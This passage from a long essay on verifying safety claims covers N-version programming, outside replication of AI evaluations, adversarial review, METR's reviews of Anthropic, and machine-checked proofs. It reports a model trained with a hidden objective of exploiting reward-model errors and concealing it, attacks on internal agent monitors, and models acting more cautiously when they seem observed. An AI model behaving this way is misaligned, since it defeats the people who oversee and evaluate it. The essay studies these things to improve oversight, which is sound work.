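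In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincided. Two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. UCLA had also used students, and its 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs could differ little. In a NASA experiment, four universities produced 20 programs by a process close to UCLA's. The researchers, who included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

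The reply is convincing on independence, the only thing Knight and Leveson said they had disproved. It is less clear how strongly failures coincide in other software. Bishop suspects that the anti-missile problem is close to a worst case. Many of its conditions are true if any group of radar points satisfies them, so a mistake about one group stays hidden whenever another group makes the condition true. The mistakes show only when no other group does, and this happens on the same inputs for every program. But the NASA problem offers little scope for this effect, and its programs still failed together.

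The critics' argument about process also had some merit. According to Bishop, a later flight-control experiment had better programs and fewer shared faults. In that experiment, the average group of three programs failed about one-thirteenth as often as a single program.

Voting also reduced failures in the 1986 experiment. The average program failed on 0.07 percent of inputs and the average group of three on 0.004 percent, or 1 in 25,000, a 17-fold improvement. Multiplying the individual failure rates would have predicted about 1 in 900,000. For the NASA programs, Knight and Leveson's table implies a 30-fold improvement, while Bishop's later review reports only a fourfold one.

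### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

Cost had always limited N-version programming, but AI coding agents have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents running 23 AI models and asked each for three versions of the program, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. The researchers then ran those programs on a million inputs.

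Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, and one of the other 21 failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently. This comparison understates how much the agents had in common, because that one program accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, whereas fewer than three would be expected.

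One geometric mistake caused most of the problems. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that covers them. For example, if the points are nearly in a line, the circle through them is very large, but a circle just wide enough for the two outer points covers all three. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models.

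Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and counted how often a majority failed. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. The majority never failed in 68 percent of the groups, compared with 56 percent of single programs that never failed. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

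The fall from 387 to 131 overstates the benefit of voting, because more than half of the single-program failures came from the one bad program, which its two partners nearly always outvote. The other 47 programs failed 173 times on average.

Voting helps much less with the shared mistake. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and the published totals fit almost exactly if all 18 failed on the same 419 inputs. A program picked at random has a 37.5 percent chance of being one of the 18. A group of three has a 31.3 percent chance of containing at least two of them, and would then fail on all 419. By the same calculation, groups drawn from the 47 ordinary programs would fail about 136 times on average, only a fifth less often than the programs alone. In the 1986 experiment, no fault appeared in more than four of the 27 programs, which helps explain why voting achieved so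 much more there.

These counts come from one problem, with one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so another set of programs could give quite different counts. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve mostly older and smaller models on 224 programming-contest problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have given. With three programs, the share was almost the same, at 43 percent. When all the programs came from the same model, the share dropped below 30 percent. Varying the prompts made almost no difference, even with requests for unconventional solutions. Failures coincided most on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, which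 ordinary tests are also most likely to omit.

None of these experiments used networks that interpret images, but two runway networks could easily struggle with the same cases. Both teams might train on photographs from the same large airports, where the runway paint is fresh. AI models that act as judges have a similar problem with correlated errors. A reviewer should therefore reject the argument that 459 clean landings for each network are enough. The reviewer can instead treat the two networks as one system and count only joint failures, but that test requires 46,050 landings without one. A second network makes the system more likely to pass, but doesn't reduce the number of landings required.

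### Repeated evaluations of AI models

Most outsiders couldn't afford to rebuild a leading language model, so they rerun a developer's tests or design their own. Even in a rerun, the score depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. The tester chooses the instructions, tools, time limit and number of attempts. In a test for dangerous abilities, poor elicitation makes the model look safer than it is.

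*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* compares scores on the same subset of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic got 0.21 for its model Sonnet 3.6, while METR had previously got 0.51. Anthropic's score for the next version, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24, so the gap between testers was ten times the gap between models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so part of the gap between testers may come from how each measured success. According to the same article, other researchers redid some of Meta's tests of hacking ability with better elicitation and found much stronger performance. The author picked these cases as examples of bad practice, so they show that large gaps occur but not how common they are.

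Some evidence also favours the developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested leading models released between 2023 and 2025 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and most developers' published scores were close to its own. But developers want high scores on GPQA, so they have good reason to get the best performance from their models. A low score is more convenient for them on a test for dangerous abilities, and the close agreement on GPQA does not show that they try as hard on such tests.

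Comparisons between results from different organisations are rare. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their results differed by more than 5 percent. That threshold was the same regardless of the number of test questions, so chance could explain some of the differences.

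Outsiders usually cannot find the cause of a difference from the published record. In 96.5 percent of cases, the reports left out at least one setting that an outsider would need for a rerun, such as the maximum length of an answer. For tests of models working as agents, none of the reports gave all the required information.

Developers do not always promise to let outsiders replicate their results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated OpenAI's framework at 25 percent on third-party replication. The framework provided for outside evaluation only when OpenAI considered deeper testing necessary, and then only "when available and feasible".

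An outsider with enough access can check a conclusion that no benchmark would settle. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with a section on the danger that its models might automate AI research. It then gave METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

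METR also made its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, which at least tells readers where they are relying on its judgement. METR had access to the redacted evidence but reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about what to make of it.

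## Adversarial review

Anyone who must rely on METR's judgement will want to know how hard METR tried to prove Anthropic wrong. Replication doesn't require anyone to try to disprove a safety claim, but adversarial review rewards reviewers for showing that one is false. The reward may be money, such as the bounties software companies pay for reports of security holes, or reputation.

An adversarial reviewer would look for a landing that the runway network gets wrong, perhaps by filming approaches at an airfield that resurfaced its runway last week. An outsider who replicates the developer's test has a different job, which is complete whether or not the results agree. An auditor in the ordinary sense compares records with a standard or with the developer's own statements, and might confirm that the 50,000 landings took place. AI developers tend to describe outside review in terms closer to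 an audit. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, writes that third-party assessments may help confirm safety claims or build confidence in them, although it also values the independent methods that outsiders bring.

People rewarded for finding flaws may report trivial ones, so somebody else has to decide which findings are real. They also pick the hardest cases, so one bad landing at the resurfaced airfield does not refute the claim that the network fails in at most 1 landing in 10,000. It does refute a claim that allows no exceptions, such as the claim that the network can handle every type of runway in its table of conditions. The claim that a language model has no hidden objective also allows no exceptions.

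### What a clean result is worth

A confirmed flaw is easy to interpret. If the reviewers find nothing, the component may be sound, or they may have missed something.

Let q be the chance, before the review, that the component has a serious flaw of the kind the reviewers are looking for. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that they find such a flaw if it is there. Take 1,000 components with q at 0.2 and d at 0.7. Of the 200 flawed ones, the reviewers catch 140 and pass 60. They also pass the 800 sound ones. So 60 of the 860 components that pass are flawed, or about 7 percent. In general,

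P(flaw | clean result) = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

The numerator is the share of components that are flawed and pass review, and the denominator is the share that pass, flawed or not.

| Detection rate d | Chance of a flaw after a clean result, if q was 2% | If q was 20% | If q was 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 15% | 41% |
| 0.7 | 0.6% | 7% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 2.4% | 9% |
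| 0.99 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |

The prior chance of a flaw, q, makes a large difference, but it is usually somebody's opinion, and the review does not establish it. The review's contribution depends entirely on d, the chance that it would catch a flaw if there were one. A clean result multiplies any prior odds of a flaw by 1 − d. If d is 0.7, odds of 1 to 4 fall to 3 to 40. If d is 0.1, they hardly change. Yet the two reports may look identical, because reviewers who spent an afternoon and reviewers who would have caught almost anything can both write that they found no serious flaw.

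The formula assumes that reviewers never reject a sound component. If they rejected a fifth of the sound components, the 7 percent would rise to nearly 9 percent, because fewer sound ones would pass.

Hiring a second team helps if it misses different flaws from the first. Two independent teams, each with a detection rate of 0.7, would together catch 91 percent of flaws, and the remaining chance of a flaw would fall from 7 percent to about 2 percent. But if any competent team finds the same 70 percent of flaws and no team finds the rest, each team's detection rate is still 0.7 and the second team adds nothing. Eckhardt and Lee described the same problem with separately written programs.

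### Measuring the detection rate

As with code inspection, nobody can calculate d from the review of a real component, because nobody knows what the reviewers missed. The only direct way to measure it is to plant flaws and count how many the reviewers find.

The best-known exercise of this kind with a language model took place in 2025, when researchers at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model would even exploit errors in the scoring and hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know the objective then had up to three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause. Three of the teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, as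 a customer would, did not find it.

Access probably explains the difference, but only one team, the fourth, worked without the weights and the training data. Because it lacked both, its failure does not show which mattered more.

Three successes in three attempts are weak evidence of a high detection rate. A team that finds such flaws only 37 percent of the time would still succeed in all three attempts 1 time in 20. With d at 0.37 and q at 0.2, a clean result would leave about a 14 percent chance of a flaw. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because all three teams were looking for the same flaw in the same model. To show with 95 percent confidence that d is at least 0.9, a team would have to find 29 planted flaws in a row. At three days each, this would take 87 days, in addition to the time needed to train 29 flawed models.

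A team that finds 7 of 10 planted flaws has a measured detection rate of 0.7, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.93. If the chance of a flaw before the review, q, was 0.2, the chance of a flaw after a clean result ranges from under 2 percent to 14 percent across that interval.

### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

A detection rate measured on planted flaws applies to real ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. There are good reasons to think the planted ones are easier. The teams in 2025 knew they were taking part in an exercise, so they had reason to keep looking when their early ideas failed. A reviewer who expects most models to be sound has less reason to continue. The researchers also planted the objective partly by training the model on documents that described the scoring errors, and three of the teams could search the data containing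 them. An objective that a model picks up by trial and error during training might leave no such evidence in the data.

People can also only plant flaws they can imagine, and reviewers from the same field will probably imagine similar ones. In the runway example, an engineer who thinks of unpainted runways could plant a dependence on painted numbers, and a reviewer who thinks of the same case would find it. The exercise would give no information about a weakness neither had thought of.

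A planted flaw may also be harder to find than a real one, because somebody hid it on purpose, whereas a flaw that arose by accident may be poorly hidden. Reviewers could collect evidence on which kind is harder. The Bosch researchers added real faults to their list when readers found them. Reviewers of AI models could keep a similar record of flaws that come to light after a review, and check what share of them the review had found. If that share is far below the detection rate for planted flaws, the planted ones were too easy to find.

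Developers already rely on this kind of experience in their safety arguments. One major claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour, unnoticed by the company, is "very unlikely". One of the four supporting claims, based on Anthropic's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", is only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". The other three are that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so every supporting claim is weaker than the claim it supports. This is legitimate if the four bodies of evidence are at least partly independent, but much less convincing if one blind spot could affect them all, for example if the model recognises when it is being tested. The report lists that possibility among its limitations.

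### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic includes both adversarial review and something closer to an audit. In the most plainly adversarial part, in early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. According to METR's *Updates* page, the employee found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar result at OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had worked for three weeks.

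We do not need the detection rate, d, to interpret these results, because the outsiders demonstrated the vulnerabilities. The results also show that the companies' own checks had missed weaknesses that one or two outsiders could find in three weeks. Fixing those weaknesses does not show that few remain, and we would again need to know d to interpret a clean result from a second attempt.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's written risk reports are less adversarial, since METR aims to judge the argument rather than to defeat it. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy, and found that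 the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

The next review was much more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed but judged that the report's evidence was not enough to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate replies to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research dangerously before then.

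Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a "no", and METR caught the mistake. This small, accidental error tested the review much as a planted flaw would, but nobody knows how many other errors METR missed.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of outside evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. A reviewer can thus accept a claim while rejecting the argument for it. This matters because the same argument may be reused for the next model, when outside evidence no longer supports the claim. The report also relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR saw some of this material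 through other collaborations and did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

By autumn the question had become more pressing, because Anthropic's models were speeding up its research. In the public version of its August report, the company wrote that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. There the company gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. If that was right, the public statement was accurate, but only a reviewer who could compare the two versions could have seen how close the figure was to 2.

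METR's separate assessment in November was its most thorough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. The evidence included data on training, the computing power devoted to each type of work, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

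Much of the public evidence rests on an index that combines benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could conclude that progress had accelerated a lot or hardly at all. METR's overall estimate was about 2, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

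The redacted evidence, which METR had found most informative, might have narrowed this range for readers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration could continue.

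Earlier reviews lost much less to redaction. METR stated that the information redacted from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was not important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing. However, they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. The reviewers with the deepest access had the most confidential information to protect, and the public saw less of their reasoning.

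### Independence, pay and access

To interpret a clean report, readers need to know the chance that the reviewers would both find a flaw and report it. Pay and friendship can affect whether reviewers report what they find, so they can matter as much as skill. Suppose the chance of a flaw before the review, q, is 20 percent. If a team finds 90 percent of flaws but would report only half of those, its effective detection rate is 45 percent, and a clean report leaves a 12 percent chance of a flaw. If an equally skilled team reports everything it finds, the remaining chance is 2.4 percent.

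The best evidence on pay comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with a different system. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of pay.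 AI evaluations are also far less routine than chimney readings, but AI developers who choose their own evaluators are in much the same position as the factories that chose their own auditors.

METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment, although it did receive free tokens for using Anthropic's models. Other funders committed about $71 million to METR over six months in 2026. Taking no payment from Anthropic removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves others. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It is harder for them to avoid depending on that company for access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of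 its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

Since October, the two organisations have worked even more closely. Anthropic now gives METR what it calls employee-like access, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have company equipment and workspace. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warns that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. But he also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million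 documents are no more use than none. It is difficult to follow both pieces of advice. Supervisors who work inside banks face the same difficulty, although a bank has no power to remove them.

Redaction is a separate threat to candour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised that the company will not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko also interviewed, still expects redactions to be a political and commercial question. Letting a third party, such as a regulator or a court, see the full report and judge the redactions would partly address this, because the developer would have to defend each redaction to someone who had read the removed text.

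Reviewers' access can also distort what they see. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. An evaluator using an employee's account may therefore see slightly better behavior than the public does. Reviewers could reduce this problem by repeating some tests from ordinary accounts.

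### Whether companies act on the findings

Finding a flaw makes a system safer only if somebody fixes it or decides not to use the system. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for evidence of this in 449 evaluations from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk (86 percent), it found no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company. It also traced the influence of a wider group of 211 findings on public policy. Some uptake followed in 40 cases, but only one involved binding action.

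The 86 percent is the share of findings that drew no public response explicitly attributed by the company to the evaluation, so it can include problems that companies fixed. Companies may have good reasons not to announce that they have closed a security hole, and they may fix a problem that they had found themselves. But outsiders cannot distinguish an unannounced repair from no repair, so they cannot assume that a published flaw is gone.

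METR's reviews have changed some of what Anthropic writes. After its critical review of the February risk report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version and prepared a second review for that revision. Revising a report is a much smaller step than changing a model or delaying its release.

### What the rules require

In late 2026, American law did more to encourage outside review of the most capable models than to require it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to hire any. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits from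 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing the law by the think tank Carnegie Endowment, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they know the most about the technology. Public bodies get powers to verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks. The approach depends on companies disclosing enough to verify, and the companies' own frameworks are uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks five leading developers had recently published sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

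The written commitments in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI go further. Developers who sign the code agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

Britain has taken a different approach. In April 2026, a member of parliament asked the government about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied that the government believed the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. Most checking would then happen after development, when the developer has already paid for the model and has the most to lose from a bad result.

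The newest American commitments are voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic signed the accord and works with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. As Anthropic describes the pledge, either auditors or evaluators are enough, so a company could apparently keep it by having an accounting firm check its procedures, without anyone trying to make a model fail. In September, Krywko reported that there was no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

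## Machine-checked proof

A valid mathematical proof covers every case its statement describes, while an adversarial reviewer can try only some of the cases a system might face. Proofs about real systems are often longer than the systems themselves, but a computer can check them, so no reviewer has to read them.

### How a small program checks a long proof

A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. For example, one rule allows "B" to be written down once "A" and "if A then B" have been established. A checking program confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by some rule. The program only compares symbols, so it doesn't need to interpret A and B or be able to find proofs. The proof can come from a careless person or a language model, because the checker should reject any wrong step.

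Lean, the most popular such system among mathematicians, has more elaborate rules but the same design. Its kernel, a small program, checks every proof (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026). A new proof can cite Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). The software engineer Adam Langley points out in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that, in principle, once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists.

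People still have to read the statement being proved. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right to most readers. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is worse, because Lean will accept a valid proof of it. OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with Lean code in October 2026, and Buzzard counts about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

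Some statements are also long. Buzzard describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

Reviewers also need to read the assumptions a proof relies on. Lean lets an author add axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, so a dishonest author could add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. A simple command lists the axioms any theorem depends on, and mathematicians expect to find only Lean's three standard ones. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises treating an unreviewed AI-generated proof as if its author were trying to cheat.

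### When the checker is wrong

The kernel is a program too, and in July 2026 it accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after it was reported.

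Lean users guard against such bugs by running a second checker written by other people. But a slightly outdated version of nanoda, the main second checker, also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design. Checkers can therefore fail together for the same reasons as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

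Breitner recalls that people had found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel until 2026, when AI models became good at looking for them. He responded with con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under his supervision, with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that trusting con-leche still means trusting Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof, and the software that compiles and runs con-leche, where a bug could make it misbehave. Breitner therefore also produced con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language with a different compiler, so that one compiler error is unlikely to affect both.

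### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. At the speed of Lucent's code inspections, one person would need about 200 years to read the code.

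The Lean community certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four criteria, which follow Buzzard's blog post.

The first is that the statement is correct. It is one line of Lean: if the Riemann zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Specialists had vetted this line and the definitions it depends on as part of Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it sixteen months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

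The code also had to compile without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output file.

The third criterion is that the code proves this statement and not one that only looks like it. An author can redefine a familiar name somewhere in 175,187 files, so that a line that looks like the Riemann hypothesis means something else. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves, and both reported a match.

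Finally, the proof had to be valid. Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, and these could in theory tamper with the checker. To avoid this, the volunteers exported the proof as about 62 gigabytes of plain data and ran several checkers on it. Sutherland (2026) recorded the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three, both on large computers. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check it because they did not support one type of definition that it used.

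Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in 76,000 lines. Volunteers had already tried to shrink the original by deleting unused code, but they could remove only about 8 percent, and the result never compiled. Sernau's team rewrote the proof instead. The new version builds in one or two hours on a machine with 12 processor cores, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful server, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six checkers he ran accepted the new version.

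The short version made the theorem easier to check but hardly more certain, because it reworks the same argument. It also made the proof easier for people to study. At the Lucent rate, one reader would need about eleven months for its 76,000 lines, though dense proof code probably takes longer to read than a compiler. A second edition has 300,000 lines and explanatory notes. Mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they could explain why, and even Rubinstein's own 265-page guide to the argument still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

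### Proofs about ordinary software

A safety reviewer may be content to know that a statement is true without knowing why. But a proof catches behaviour that nobody asked for only if the statement rules it out. For the spoiler function, the statement could be that the software extends the spoilers only when both main gears carry weight and both levers are at idle. The programmer's extra 60-knot line makes this false, so no proof of it exists, and the failed attempt would expose the line. If the engineers had instead written that the spoilers extend whenever those conditions hold, the extra line wouldn't violate the statement and the proof would succeed.

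Specialists have long applied mathematical analysis to critical code, including reactor software, but full proofs were too expensive for most projects. Langley cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. AI has lowered that cost. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved important security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs run to 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify the properties and describe how the processor behaves. One person could read those 26,000 lines in about four months at the Lucent rate, but would probably miss some faults, as readers of code do.

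A neural network's weights mean nothing to a reader, but a computer can still follow the arithmetic.

### Interval bounds on a tiny network

Suppose a network takes an image of two pixels, and a positive output means "runway". The first layer computes the sum of the two pixels' brightnesses and the first brightness minus the second, then replaces any negative result with zero. The second layer subtracts the second result from the first. For an image with brightnesses 3 and 2, the first layer gives 5 and 1, and the output is 4.

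The claim to prove is that the output stays positive if each pixel changes by up to 1. The first pixel can then range from 2 to 4 and the second from 1 to 3. Testers could try thousands of combinations and still miss some. Interval bound propagation instead passes these full ranges through each layer and records the lowest and highest values that could come out.

| Step | First pixel 2 to 4 | First pixel 2 to 3 | First pixel 3 to 4 |
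|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 to 7 | 3 to 6 | 4 to 7 |
| Difference | −1 to 3 | −1 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Difference, with negatives set to zero | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Output | 0 to 7 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 7 |

The lowest output in the first column is the smallest sum minus the largest difference, 3 − 3 = 0, so the claim remains unproved. This bound is too low, because the sum is 3 only when the pixels are 2 and 1, and the difference is then 1. The true range of the output is 2 to 6. An interval always contains every output the network can produce, but it may also contain others, so the method can fail to prove a true claim.

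It helps to split the first pixel's range into a lower and an upper half, which the last two columns treat separately. The output is at least 1 in both halves, and together they cover every case, so the claim holds for all the images in the range, including those with fractional brightnesses, which nobody could list.

Splitting takes much more computation on larger networks. Each neuron whose value could be negative or not can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could give about 10⁹⁰ cases. Modern verifiers reduce this number by tracking how each value depends on the inputs, then splitting only where they need to. In the example, this tracking would have shown that most of the first pixel's effect cancels out.

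### What researchers have proved about real networks

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its 45 networks has 300 neurons, takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and chooses between "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn. In 2017, researchers at Stanford published proofs of rules for these networks. One rule was that a network must not choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

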